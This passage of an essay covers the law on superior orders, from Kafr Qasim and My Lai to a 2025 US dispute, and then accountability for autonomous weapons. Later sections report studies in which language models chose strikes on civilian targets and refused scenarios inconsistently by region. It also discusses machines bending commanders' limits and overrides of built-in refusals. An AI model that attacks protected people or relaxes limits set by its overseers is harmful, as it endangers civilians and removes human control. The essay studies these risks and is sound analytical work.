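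The victors' position was less consistent than it later appeared. Britain's attorney general told Parliament that English law did not recognise the German rule on superior orders (Hansard, 1921). Yet Lassa Oppenheim wrote in the leading English textbook that soldiers who broke the laws of war on their government's orders were not war criminals. Green records that the book's editor reversed this passage in 1940, and that Britain and the United States then amended their army manuals to match. When defendants after the Second World War relied on the old text, a tribunal answered that army regulations are not a source of international law. The answer was sound, but the Allies had changed their rule only shortly before applying it to their enemies.

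Under Article 8 of the 1945 charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried Germany's surviving leaders, a superior's order could reduce a defendant's punishment but could not free him from responsibility. In 1950 a United Nations commission restated the principle and added the condition that "a moral choice was in fact possible" for the person who obeyed. This condition would help a soldier who faced execution for refusing. Many Germans later claimed to have been in that position, but historians have found little sign that men were executed for refusing to murder civilians.

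### The black flag

On 29 October 1956, hours before Israel attacked Egypt, the Israeli army moved the start of the night curfew in Arab villages near the Jordanian border from 9 p.m. to 5 p.m. People working outside the village of Kafr Qasim did not know about the change. Bilsky recounts in *Kufr Qassem* that Major Shmuel Melinki of the border police asked Colonel Issachar Shadmi what to do about a civilian who came home unaware of the curfew. Shadmi replied that he wanted no sentiment and no arrests, and added in Arabic, "God have mercy on them". That evening border policemen under Lieutenant Gabriel Dahan stopped villagers returning from work, lined many of them up and shot them, killing 49 people.

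A military court convicted Melinki, Dahan and six of their subordinates in 1958. The presiding judge, Benjamin Halevi, wrote that the illegality of a manifestly unlawful order must wave over it "like a black flag". The violation had to be obvious to anyone whose eye was not blind and whose heart was not corrupt. Formal or obscure illegality, or illegality that only legal scholars could detect, was not enough. According to *Black Flag at a Crossroads* (2013), the trial established this doctrine in Israeli military law.

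Halevi appealed to a reaction that some people evidently did not have at the time. Middle East Eye, reporting on trial documents that Israel withheld for decades, quotes someone who said, "Today I find this unreasonable. At the time, I thought it was reasonable." The legal test avoids this problem because it depends on what the accused should have seen rather than what he felt. But other people did have the reaction. Officers in several nearby villages had received similar orders, and most of them let latecomers go home.

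The judgment made the duty to refuse famous, but the punishments were mild. Time's *Israel Day of Atonement* reports prison terms of seven to 17 years. The court spared the men life imprisonment mainly because none of them had initiated the order. Bilsky writes that the convicted men were later pardoned and that the defence establishment promoted them. JTA's *Military Tribunal Terms Shooting Order in Kfar Kassem Illegal* reported that the court had called Colonel Shadmi's order manifestly illegal. At a separate trial, however, he received only a token fine.

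### My Lai

American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam on 16 March 1968. Lieutenant William Calley, who led one of the platoons, said that his captain had ordered the killings, which the captain denied. A court martial convicted Calley in 1971 of murdering at least 22 people. The judge had told the military jury that orders were no defence if Calley knew they were unlawful, or if a person "of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. On appeal, Calley's lawyers argued for a standard that even the least intelligent soldier could meet. The appeal court replied that even the most ignorant soldier in Vietnam would have known that he could not kill infants and unarmed captives. Calley served only a few years, mostly under house arrest, and nobody else was convicted.

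Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson was flying a scout helicopter over the village that morning with two crewmen, Glenn Andreotta and Lawrence Colburn. He marked wounded civilians with smoke so that troops would help them, then saw soldiers kill people he had marked. When he saw Americans approaching villagers in a shelter, he landed between them and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they shot at the villagers. He persuaded other pilots to land and fly the villagers to safety. His crew later rescued a child from a ditch full of bodies. Thompson reported the killing to his superiors, and an order went out by radio to stop it.

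Thompson belonged to an aviation unit, and nobody had ordered him to kill anyone, so he intervened more than he refused. On the ground, several soldiers did refuse to fire. Their refusals kept them from committing murder, but other men shot the people they had spared. Thompson could do more because he had a helicopter, two armed crewmen who agreed with him, and superiors outside the company. Refusal is a stronger check when the person refusing can also report the crime to someone with the power to stop it. In 1998, the Army awarded Thompson and his two crewmen the Soldier's Medal for their intervention, Andreotta posthumously.

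### How narrow the test is

The Rome Statute of 1998, which created the International Criminal Court, permits a defence of superior orders, which was not allowed at Nuremberg. Under Article 33, the defence applies only if the defendant was legally obliged to obey the order, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defence matters mainly for war crimes.

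An order to shoot prisoners fails the last condition. An order to bomb the warehouse in the earlier example, with nine expected civilian casualties, would almost certainly pass it, because the pilot may not know enough to judge whether nine is excessive. Schieman makes the same point in *The Soldier's Share* with the American fire-bombing of Japanese cities in 1945. Robert McNamara, who had helped plan the raids, later said that he and General Curtis LeMay, who commanded them, had behaved as war criminals. Schieman says he has never heard anyone suggest prosecuting the bombardiers. Under this test, it is therefore easier to hold a lieutenant with a rifle responsible than a bomber crew, although the crew may kill far more people.

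The duty to disobey is narrow for good reasons. A unit in which every soldier reviewed the law before firing could not fight, and a private usually knows less than his superiors. In a 1970 lesson plan, the US Army told soldiers not to presume that an order was illegal, to ask for clarification if it was unclear, and to disregard it if the superior persisted in ordering a crime. Green doubted that the plan's author had ever met a regular sergeant. He warned that a commander in battle might have a disobedient soldier tried and shot on the spot, and that convicting the commander later would be little help to the dead soldier. A soldier who wrongly refuses also risks punishment, while one who wrongly obeys is safe unless the crime was obvious, so most soldiers in doubt will obey.

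### Citizens in uniform

West Germany wrote a broader right to refuse into its Soldiers Act of 1956. Soldiers must obey, but ignoring an order that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose is not disobedience. They must not follow an order if doing so would be a crime. Those who follow such an order are guilty only if they recognised the crime or it was obvious in the circumstances. Superiors may give orders only for official purposes and within the law.

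The Act reflects the principle of *Innere Führung*, roughly "inner leadership", which treats the soldier as a citizen in uniform who keeps his conscience and most of his civil rights. Sonnenberger sees it as the later form of an ethical strand in German initiative that had earlier appeared as a commander's responsibility to preserve his unit. Sponeck had used that responsibility to justify his retreat from Kerch. After 1956 a German soldier could also appeal to a duty to people outside his unit.

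In 2003 Major Florian Pfaff of the German army refused to work on a military software project because he feared that it would support the American invasion of Iraq. The army demoted him, but the Federal Administrative Court overturned the demotion in 2005, holding that the constitution's guarantee of freedom of conscience protected him. Pfaff's task was far from any killing, and the order to do it was not manifestly unlawful. An army that tolerates such refusals becomes somewhat less reliable, but it may learn of a doubtful project sooner.

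### The American dispute over unlawful orders

American military law presumes that orders are lawful, and soldiers who disobey them do so at their own risk. The presumption doesn't apply to a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. On 18 November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the armed forces or intelligence agencies, released a video telling service members that they can and must refuse illegal orders. They didn't name any, and one of them, Senator Elissa Slotkin, told ABC News that she knew of none but was troubled by the legal reasoning behind recent military strikes.

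President Trump called the video seditious behaviour, punishable by death. His press secretary later said Trump did not want to execute the lawmakers, and accused them of encouraging troops to defy lawful orders. The Pentagon opened an investigation of Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain still subject to military law. It reminded troops that orders are presumed lawful and said a service member's "personal philosophy" did not excuse disobeying them. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, censured Kelly and began proceedings to reduce his retired rank and pay. Kelly sued, arguing that he had only restated the law. In February a grand jury declined to indict the lawmakers, and a federal judge temporarily blocked Kelly's punishment, finding that it probably violated his right to free speech. Hegseth said he would appeal.

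The lawmakers and the Pentagon were each partly right about the law. The duty the lawmakers described exists, but they did not mention how few orders it covers. The Pentagon correctly described a presumption but gave little attention to its exception.

*The Washington Post* reported on 28 November that on 2 September American forces in the Caribbean had struck a boat suspected of carrying drugs, then struck again and killed two survivors in the wreckage. The White House confirmed the second strike and said that Admiral Frank Bradley had ordered it lawfully. Members of Congress who watched the video disagreed about it. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, saw two men trying to right a boat and stay in the fight, while Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, saw shipwrecked men who could not get away. The Pentagon's own manual on the law of war gives firing on the shipwrecked as an example of a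 clearly illegal order. The rule was as simple as it had been in 1921, but people could still disagree about whether it covered the two men. Many lawyers also denied that the United States was at war with drug smugglers, in which case the first strike was unlawful too. A junior officer will struggle to see a campaign as clearly illegal when the government's lawyers have approved all of it.

### Sparrow's argument

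All these rules assume that somebody who could have refused carried out the order. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow asked what happens when nobody did. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under the direction of a sophisticated artificial intelligence. It deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding them would cost too much. There was no malfunction and no confusion in its orders. His argument runs roughly as follows:

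1. An army may use a weapon only if people can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. They cannot fairly blame the designers for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does.
3. They cannot fairly blame the commander who sent it.
4. They cannot fairly blame the machine.
5. So an army may not use such a weapon.

Sparrow supports the opening premise by appealing to respect. He argues that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided on their deaths and why. He adds that the laws of war would lose much of their force if there were nobody to prosecute. He accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, but objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody to blame.

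The designers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose wrongly. More importantly, a weapon that learns from experience may do things they could neither predict nor control, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown children do. When the commander fires artillery, she accepts the risk that shells will go astray and answers for the results, but a shell doesn't pick its own target. Sparrow thinks that the more the machine really chooses, the less fair it is to blame her for its choice.

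A machine could be punished only if it could suffer in a way that moved us, so that we would feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that any machine will meet this condition, an objection that The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls "no appropriate subject of punishment". If a machine did meet it, the army would have gained little, because losing that machine would be as bad as losing a soldier.

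Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act on their own decisions but don't understand enough to deserve full blame. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting and using children under fifteen. The court did not have to decide how much blame he bore for each thing the children did, because sending them to fight was itself the crime. A law could treat the use of an uncontrollable weapon the same way. Sparrow might welcome such a law, since it amounts to the ban he wants, but under it someone would be responsible after all.

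### Sharing the soldier's blame

Schieman argues that an agent's autonomy doesn't remove everyone else's responsibility. If it did, he says, no soldier would ever have been autonomous, because soldiers fight for the ends of a political community. Soldiers and commanders have always shared the blame for wrongful killing, and one person's share doesn't reduce another's.

Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American private in Iraq. In 2006 Green and other soldiers left their checkpoint, raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl, Abeer Qassim Hamzah al-Janabi, and killed her parents and six-year-old sister. The army had waived Green's criminal record to enlist him. On a mental health screening form he had listed his interests as "None other than killing Iraqis", and he had said similar things to his battalion commander. Schieman blames both the murderers and the leaders who kept Green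 in the army despite these signs. He thinks a commander who deploys a capable machine that has no moral understanding has the same duty to recognise what it can't do and restrict it.

The Captor, an American naval mine of the 1970s, is an example of a weapon used under such restrictions. It released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. Its commanders could not supervise each launch, but they chose where and when to lay it, and had to keep it away from merchant ships as far as the mission allowed. Schieman proposes treating more sophisticated machines rather like teenagers, who get adult permissions gradually and under limits, because people tend to overestimate their judgment.

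The Captor does little to weaken Sparrow's argument, since Sparrow accepts that existing weapons resemble artillery. Steven Green's case is a closer comparison, but his superiors had plenty of warning. The hard case is a machine that passed every reasonable test and then bombed prisoners. Schieman would still blame the commander, and says of the unfairness, "so much the worse for fairness". He cites the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom an American tribunal condemned to death after the Second World War for failing to prevent his troops' atrocities in the Philippines. But Yamashita's lawyers argued that American attacks had cut him off from many of his troops, and two US Supreme Court justices dissented when the court let the sentence stand. If Yamashita could not have controlled those men, his execution was the kind of injustice that Sparrow fears.

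Blaming the institution is often more plausible. Suppose testing shows that a weapon will attack the wrong people once in 10,000 attacks, and an army uses it 50,000 times. Each commander can reasonably expect her own attack to go well. But the officials who approved the weapon could expect about five wrongful attacks, and they chose to accept them. They should have to explain why, even if no one could have predicted which attacks would go wrong. This answers Sparrow's argument as long as somebody has measured the error rate. If nobody can measure it, the officials are easier to blame because they approved the weapon anyway.

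### Courts, states and manufacturers

It is easier to identify who is morally responsible for what a machine does than to hold them legally liable. Under Additional Protocol I, commanders are liable if they had information that should have warned them of a subordinate's crime and failed to take feasible steps to prevent or punish it. Crimes of War's *Command Responsibility* notes that this applies all the way up the chain of command. But the rule requires a crime by a subordinate, and a machine can't commit one. A prosecutor would have to show that the commander herself launched an unlawful attack. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, so carelessness about how the weapon would behave may not be enough. Legislators could close this gap by making it a crime to deploy a weapon recklessly.

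States can pay when no individual is guilty. Protocol I makes a state responsible for what members of its armed forces do, and requires compensation where the case demands it. For example, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians who died on the airliner shot down by the Vincennes, without admitting legal liability. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an American appeals court had dismissed a lawsuit by families against the government and the companies that built the ship's Aegis system, because the law did not allow such claims over combat operations. The same rule might protect developers of autonomous weapons. Sparrow thinks the families also deserve to know who was at fault, and they can be compensated without ever finding out.

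Better records alone would not solve this. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Lukas Filler distinguishes traceability, which means being able to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the consequences. He thinks machines may well leave better records than people, since a frightened officer's reasoning is also hard to reconstruct. After the Vincennes shot down the airliner, investigators could see from the Aegis system's data what had gone wrong. Yet no court-martial followed, and the captain later received a medal for his period of command.

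Filler worries most that leaders will use layers of computation as a "moral car wash", so that a killing seems technically authorised and nobody feels they chose it. Blame may then fall on a junior operator who had little real power to intervene, while senior leaders plead ignorance. He prefers the navy's rule that captains are responsible for a collision even if they were asleep, since they are supposed to have trained a crew that can sail safely without them. Under the same rule, the people who set a weapon's limits would answer for what it does within them. The rule is clear enough to use, but it depends on superiors being willing to relieve the captain.

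### Would machines refuse?

Even if somebody always answered afterwards for what a machine did, an army of machines might make some crimes easier to commit. A commander who wants a massacre needs people to carry it out, and one of them may refuse or report it. If each of 100 soldiers independently had a 2 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is about 87 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Soldiers influence each other, so the real chance may be much lower. At My Lai individual refusals didn't stop the killing, but the officers who let villagers go home near Kafr Qasim saved lives. In August 1991 members of an elite Soviet unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, which helped to defeat a coup.

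The law holds soldiers individually liable, and Kalpouzos argues that this makes sense only on the assumption that their own sense of humanity survives while they fight for the collective. He calls that assumption a fiction. The historical record partly supports his scepticism. The German armed forces carried out enormous crimes with few refusals, and the Leipzig, Kafr Qasim and My Lai cases all reached the courts because men had obeyed orders.

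Defenders of machines reply that designers could build in the ability to refuse orders, as Arkin proposed, and that machines don't kill out of rage or hatred. No machine would have done what Steven Green did to the al-Janabi family. The absence of these emotions is a real advantage against crimes that soldiers commit on their own, but it doesn't help against crimes that leaders order calmly. The submarine officers in 1918 and the border policemen in 1956 were not in a rage when they received their orders. Filler adds that a machine can apply a rule consistently without recognising when the result is morally indefensible.

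A built-in refusal could still stop some ordered crimes. If a weapon were built not to fire on people it recognised as prisoners, a lieutenant or captain could not make it do so, and threats or pressure from comrades would have no effect. It might be more dependable than a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier. But somebody has to be able to change its software, and armies will want an override in case it wrongly refuses to fire on an attacking enemy. A government that controlled both could remove the refusal from every machine at once. To get the same result from soldiers, it would have to persuade, frighten or replace many people, any of whom might reveal the order. Giving the override to someone outside the chain of command, such as a judge or a legislative committee, would restore part of the check, as long as the government respected their decisions.

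## Do systems that learn from data escape the argument?

Systems that learn from data escape one part of the argument, because nobody has to write down the rules they follow. But they still face the conditions that make rules for war hard to write, such as new situations, enemies who set traps, and disagreement about what matters most. In a 2026 test, the best language models respected most of the legal limits on an attack when someone described the scene to them in words. Machines have shown much less of what a commander relies on when she gives a subordinate a mission and lets him choose the method.

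### Rules that nobody writes

To make a computer recognise tanks by written rules, a programmer would have to describe a tank's tracks, turret and barrel from every angle. In machine learning, people instead collect many pictures and label each one "tank" or "not tank". The system starts with arbitrary numbers, called weights, that determine its answers. A training program compares those answers with the labels and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. After many rounds, the system can classify most new pictures that resemble the ones it trained on. Language models learn in a similar way by predicting the next piece of a text, and their makers then train them further on examples of good and bad answers.

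Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that machines can't exercise moral judgment because nobody can codify it. This doesn't apply directly to a system that learns from data, because its trained weights are a procedure that a computer can follow but nobody could read as a list of principles. Even if people can't state the rules of morality, a machine might still learn to give the right answers. Only the stronger claim that no procedure of any kind could give them would rule this out. People also learn partly from examples. Klein's fire officers recognised dangerous fires because they had seen many fires.

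A trained system can fail in the same way as Wittgenstein's pupil. His sums agree with the teacher's up to 1,000, so those examples don't distinguish the rule he has learned from the one the teacher meant. Suppose every enemy lorry in the training pictures is standing in snow and every civilian lorry is on a dry road. A system that had learned to detect snow would classify all of them correctly, but would mistake enemy lorries for civilian ones once the snow melted. More varied pictures would fix that fault, but no finite set of examples excludes every wrong rule. People could go wrong in just as many ways, yet they mostly generalise alike because they have similar bodies, upbringings and purposes. McDowell's argument can't settle in advance whether a machine generalises as people do, so this has to be tested.

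### What the training data leaves out

In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, recounts his reasons. The programmers would have to make assumptions about missiles and decoys that the enemy could change on the day of battle, and nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before using it. Other military software had become reliable because people repaired it in the field. Programmers flew to navy ships by helicopter, and there were debugging notes on the walls of trucks in Vietnam. A missile war would last 30 to 90 minutes, which would leave no time for repairs.

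Parnas was criticising programs that people wrote by hand, and he thought the artificial intelligence of his day resembled intelligence about as much as artificial flowers resemble flowers. With machine learning, programmers don't have to describe every missile, but someone still has to collect the training data before the battle. This is easier in a long war, when an army can retrain its systems on last month's footage, than in the first hours of a new one.

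Retraining also requires correct labels. A photograph of the wreck can confirm that a target was a tank, but if a drone kills a man on a motorcycle, the army may never learn whether he was a fighter. The army could use its own strike reports as labels, but if those reports undercount civilian deaths, as the coalition's did in Iraq, a system trained on them would learn that air strikes almost never kill civilians.

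Enemies can also study software more thoroughly than they can study a soldier. If they capture one weapon, they can test thousands of disguises against it, and a disguise that works will probably fool every weapon running the same version of the software. Suppose a disguise has a 10 per cent chance of fooling any one observer. It will fool about 10 of 100 soldiers who judge independently. With 100 identical machines the average is also 10, but the disguise will fool either all of them or none. An army can reduce this danger by using several designs. Soldiers who trained together also share some blind spots.

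### Prediction and judgment

Even a machine that identified everything correctly would need someone to decide what was worth attacking. Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war, build an argument on this point in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020). The paper opens with a quotation from Clausewitz, but its reasoning comes from economics. It distinguishes prediction, which fills in missing information, from judgment, which ranks the possible outcomes. This is a narrower use of "judgment" than deciding what a situation calls for. In Lindsay's example, software can forecast rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet.

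The same distinction applies at a checkpoint. Suppose software estimates a 30 per cent chance that an approaching car carries a bomb. A bomber who gets through will kill ten people, and firing on an innocent car will kill its three occupants. Leaving aside the bomber's own death, holding fire leads to 0.3 × 10 = 3 expected deaths and firing leads to 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, so firing looks better. But if the commander counts an innocent person killed by her own troops twice as heavily, the figure for firing rises to 4.2 and she should hold fire, even though the prediction hasn't changed. The prediction also doesn't determine whether the law would accept either calculation.

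In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that military reliance on AI will make people more important. When a product becomes cheaper, the things people use with it often become more valuable, as cheap bread raises the demand for butter. In the same way, they argue, as AI makes prediction easier, good data and clear judgment become more valuable, and both may be scarce in war.

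They are right that someone has to choose the aims, but this doesn't show that a person has to decide each attack. A defence ministry could set the weights for the checkpoint months in advance and let software apply them to every car. A system trained on past commanders' decisions might also absorb their priorities without anyone examining them. The people who chose the training data would then have made a moral choice, perhaps without noticing.

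Lindsay adds that data and judgment depend on institutions, the shared rules and arrangements that let people cooperate. A ride-hailing company has standard maps, records of earlier trips, a clear aim, and laws that its partners mostly obey. An army at war faces an enemy who tries to corrupt its information, and its own government may disagree about which targets are legitimate. He therefore expects armies to use AI mainly for orderly problems, and to become more bureaucratic as they try to make other problems orderly. He thought ride-hailing still needed human drivers in crowded streets, but driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. This fits his broader argument, because those taxis use mapped roads, under traffic laws, and no enemy is trying to deceive them.

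### The open sky and the city street

Ramos makes a similar distinction between the sky, which he calls structured and predictable, and a street in a war-torn city. A child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. A figure at an upstairs window could be hanging out washing or preparing to fire. Ramos argues that soldiers consider behaviour, context and social cues, whereas a computer compares pixels with patterns it has learned, which he regards as computing rather than judging.

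Lindsay asks whether war meets eight conditions that favour machine learning. He takes the conditions from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. The table applies six of them to one example of each of Ramos's settings. The entries are rough estimates.

| What suits machine learning | A missile over the open sea | A person in a city street |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clearly defined inputs and answers | Mostly, from speed, height and course | No, since the same act may be innocent or hostile |
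| Many past examples | Some, from trials and exercises | Few with known answers |
| Clear feedback | Yes, the missile hits or misses | Often none |
| Little need for common sense | Usually | No |
| Some tolerance for error | Yes, if no other aircraft are near | Very little |
| Slow change | Until the enemy has a new missile | No |

Ramos's contrast is useful, but the simplicity of a setting depends on whether civilians are present, not on altitude. The Vincennes shot down an airliner in a clear sky over the sea because civilian and military aircraft shared the airspace, while some places on the ground contain only soldiers. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* gives the example of sending a machine to clear an enemy trench, with limits on time and area. It argues that this may need no more supervision than shelling the trench, since artillery crews don't make a fresh judgment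 about each shell either. A surrendering soldier might die in both cases, though the law may reasonably set a higher standard for a weapon that could have detected him.

Saying that machines compute describes how they work, not how often they are wrong. If a machine comparing pixels were right more often than a tired soldier, people living on the street would have a reason to prefer it. Ramos's examples are more persuasive evidence that one look is not enough. Nobody can tell from a picture what the child's hidden hand is doing. A soldier can call out, change position, ask a neighbour or wait. A machine could do some of these things, and could wait with less at risk, but its designers would have to make it good at gathering more information as well as at classifying images.

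### Reliable for which task, and in whose hands?

*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that no single number can describe how reliable a weapon is, because reliability depends on the task and on the person using the weapon. A rifle that rarely jams in a laboratory will jam more often in a swamp or a sandy desert, and less often if a trained marine keeps the sand out.

Suppose a target detector is right 99 per cent of the time in open desert and 80 per cent of the time in towns, and the army runs nine-tenths of its tests in the desert and the rest in towns. The overall score is 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 80, or about 97 per cent, but a unit that uses the detector in a town will get the right answer only 80 per cent of the time.

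Users can also misuse a weapon that works exactly as its makers intended. An anti-radiation missile homes in on the strongest radio source in its field of view and generally can't distinguish military sources from civilian ones. If someone fires it where civilian transmitters are operating, it may destroy one. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* blames the user, because the missile did what anyone who understood it would have predicted. The paper also rejects direct comparisons between a machine's reliability and a soldier's, and proposes comparing people using autonomous weapons with people using ordinary ones. Bo's objection to Heller supports a similar view.

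This is sensible advice about testing, but it relies on users knowing when conditions have changed. A marine can see a sandstorm coming, but an operator may be unable to tell that a detector is processing something unlike its training pictures, because its wrong answers can appear as confident as its right ones. Opacity alone doesn't make a system unusable, since armies also rely on dogs whose minds nobody can inspect. But handlers get to know their dogs over months of working together, whereas a software update can change a system's behaviour overnight.

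### Language models under test

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, a 2025 preprint, tested how language models choose targets as a conflict develops. In each simulation, a single model played six imaginary countries through 14 turns of a crisis. Each turn, a country could take three actions from a list of 30, which included diplomatic messages, attacks on airbases, and attacks on a hospital or a refugee camp. Each model played 30 simulations. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 attacked at least one purely civilian target in two-thirds of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o in about a third, and Google's Gemini-2.5 in a sixth.

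Such attacks were a small share of the models' choices. Each simulation involved 252 choices, with six countries taking three actions per turn for 14 turns. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, or about 1.4 per cent of those choices. But the strikes came in clusters. Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90 across its 30 simulations, so the five in which it struck civilian targets must have averaged more than five strikes each. The average number of casualties assigned to a strike on a civilian or dual-use target also rose, from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. A test of a single decision could have missed both patterns.

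The study had no human players for comparison, and listing a refugee camp among the options may have suggested that attacking it was legitimate. The models are also old. Still, the study applies Goldfarb and Lindsay's point to a practical decision, concluding that an army choosing between models is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), another preprint, tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The scenarios involved problems such as human shields, protected buildings and disproportionate attacks. Three military lawyers wrote checklists for scoring the answers, and three language models applied them by majority vote. The first six models in the table ran on companies' servers, and the last three were small enough to run on a laptop.

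| Model | Refused to answer | Complied with the law | Named the relevant legal limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1% | 92.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4% | 88.5% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.4% | 82.2% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.9% | 79.0% | 75.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1% | 75.6% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.7% | 38.5% | 30.2% |
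| Phi-3 Mini | 1.5% | 35.0% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5% | 31.0% | 25.4% |

Disproportionate force accounted for 38 per cent of the violations and attacks on protected sites for 27 per cent. The large commercial models mostly erred in borderline cases, while the small ones often authorised attacks on hospitals without mentioning that the law protects them. Even the model with the best score would make many errors over a campaign. If errors were independent, a model that complied 92 per cent of the time would have about a 57 per cent chance of breaking the law at least once in ten decisions.

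Li and colleagues also scored the military quality of the plans, and the results partly support Ramos. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 out of 1 in open country and 0.80 in towns, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.85 and 0.64. But the models read descriptions of each scene, so the test didn't measure whether they could work out what the child by the road is doing.

The exact figures may be unreliable. The three models that did the scoring were also among the nine tested. The preprint dates its tests to January and February 2026, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5.4 Pro until 5 March. The lawyers turned proportionality into a checklist, but the survey of officers and scholars found that experts disagree widely about how many deaths are excessive. A high score on that part of the test may therefore mean only that a model's answers match these three lawyers' views. Nobody gave the scenarios to human officers,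 so the scores can't show whether people would do better.

Even so, the results make some earlier doubts outdated. Critics of older AI said it lacked the common sense to notice what mattered in a situation, yet the best model named nine in ten of the relevant legal limits without a programmer listing them for each case. Schieman worried about how a programmer could define "reasonable precautions". A language model can work with the phrase as it stands, much as a lawyer does, though it may apply it badly. Parnas's doubt about testing a system before its first real battle still holds, and so does the worry about labels, because written scenarios come with answers that aren't available on a battlefield.

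The best models also ran in distant data centres, which a weapon can't reach if the enemy jams its link. The small models took about half a minute per decision on a laptop at full precision. When the researchers compressed Llama-3.2-3B to make it faster, its compliance fell from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent. Small models will improve, and many weapons would use a specialised image detector instead of a language model, but a detector that recognises vehicles doesn't understand a commander's purpose.

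### Giving a machine a mission

A broken communications link is also the usual reason for giving a subordinate a mission instead of detailed orders. Diplomats and engineers have often called for "meaningful human control" over weapons, which generally means that a person understands what the machine is doing and can step in. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that this standard is too demanding when the enemy is jamming communications, and that constant supervision wastes the machine's speed. It proposes "meaningful human command" instead, in which the commander would state her intent and set limits, and the machine would choose how to act within them.

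They illustrate the proposal with a fictional story. A soldier is badly wounded, and enemy missiles make it too dangerous to send an aircraft. His commander decides to send him to a field hospital in an uncrewed vehicle. The vehicle gives her a choice of a fast route across open ground, a partly covered route under trees, and a slow, well-hidden one. She chooses the trees, tells it to put concealment before speed, and orders it to contact her with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time.

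Dust on the track makes the vehicle easier to spot, so it slows down. This adds 2 or 3 per cent to the journey, which is within its limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the only acceptable detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but it doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, because the commander wanted the soldier to reach surgery without delay or detection. The commander receives the news partway through and approves. The soldier reaches the hospital.

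The vehicle behaves somewhat like the company commander who moved to the ford. It understands the purpose, tries to report, and departs from an instruction that no longer fits. But a programmer could have written the decision as a rule, such as "if you can't reach the commander, take the shortest concealed detour". The test would be harder if the purpose changed. If the hospital had come under attack, or the soldier had died and another casualty was waiting behind, the vehicle would have to decide what its mission now was.

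The story also leaves out the hardest question about limits, because the 5 per cent limit was only a convenience. A machine with a gun might be instructed not to fire within 300 metres of a village. If it relaxed this rule to serve the larger purpose, it would be doing what the vehicle did, with much worse consequences. Commanders would have to say which limits a machine may bend and which it may never bend. Soldiers learn much of this from law and training without needing to hear it in every order.

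Hepworth and colleagues use the story to revise Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment of how far machines could meet the principles of mission command. Bunker had answered "yes and no" for shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. They change all four to "yes", with qualifications for understanding and initiative, and agree with him that mutual trust is impossible because the machine can't trust anyone. They also cite recent advances in AI, but the story can't show that real vehicles would succeed, because its writers decided that the fictional one would. It is better read as a specification for future experiments.

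### What a commander's trust rests on

Trust between a commander and a subordinate depends on at least four things: shared training, the subordinate's ability to question an order, his restraint within the commander's intent, and his accountability for what he does. Machines have shown parts of the first two but not dependable restraint, and nobody can hold them to account as an army holds a soldier.

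Shared training lets officers anticipate each other. In *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024), a group that includes US Army researchers, observe that Moltke developed officers who could predict one another's actions without being in contact. They think that habits such as repeating, discussing and rephrasing an order help staff to understand and trust each other, and that new technology often replaces these habits. A machine can repeat an order in its own words, as the fictional vehicle does before it sets off. This would catch some misunderstandings, but a fluent summary doesn't guarantee that the machine will carry out the order as the commander expects.

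Language models can also refuse an instruction, but in the tests by Li and colleagues their refusals had little to do with the law. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and complied with the law less often when it answered. The three large commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused a scenario set in the former Soviet Union, although these involved similar violence. A subordinate who objected according to the region would be a weak check on unlawful orders. It would be more useful for a subordinate to say that the building was a hospital and ask whether the commander knew, and the better models can evidently recognise that problem.

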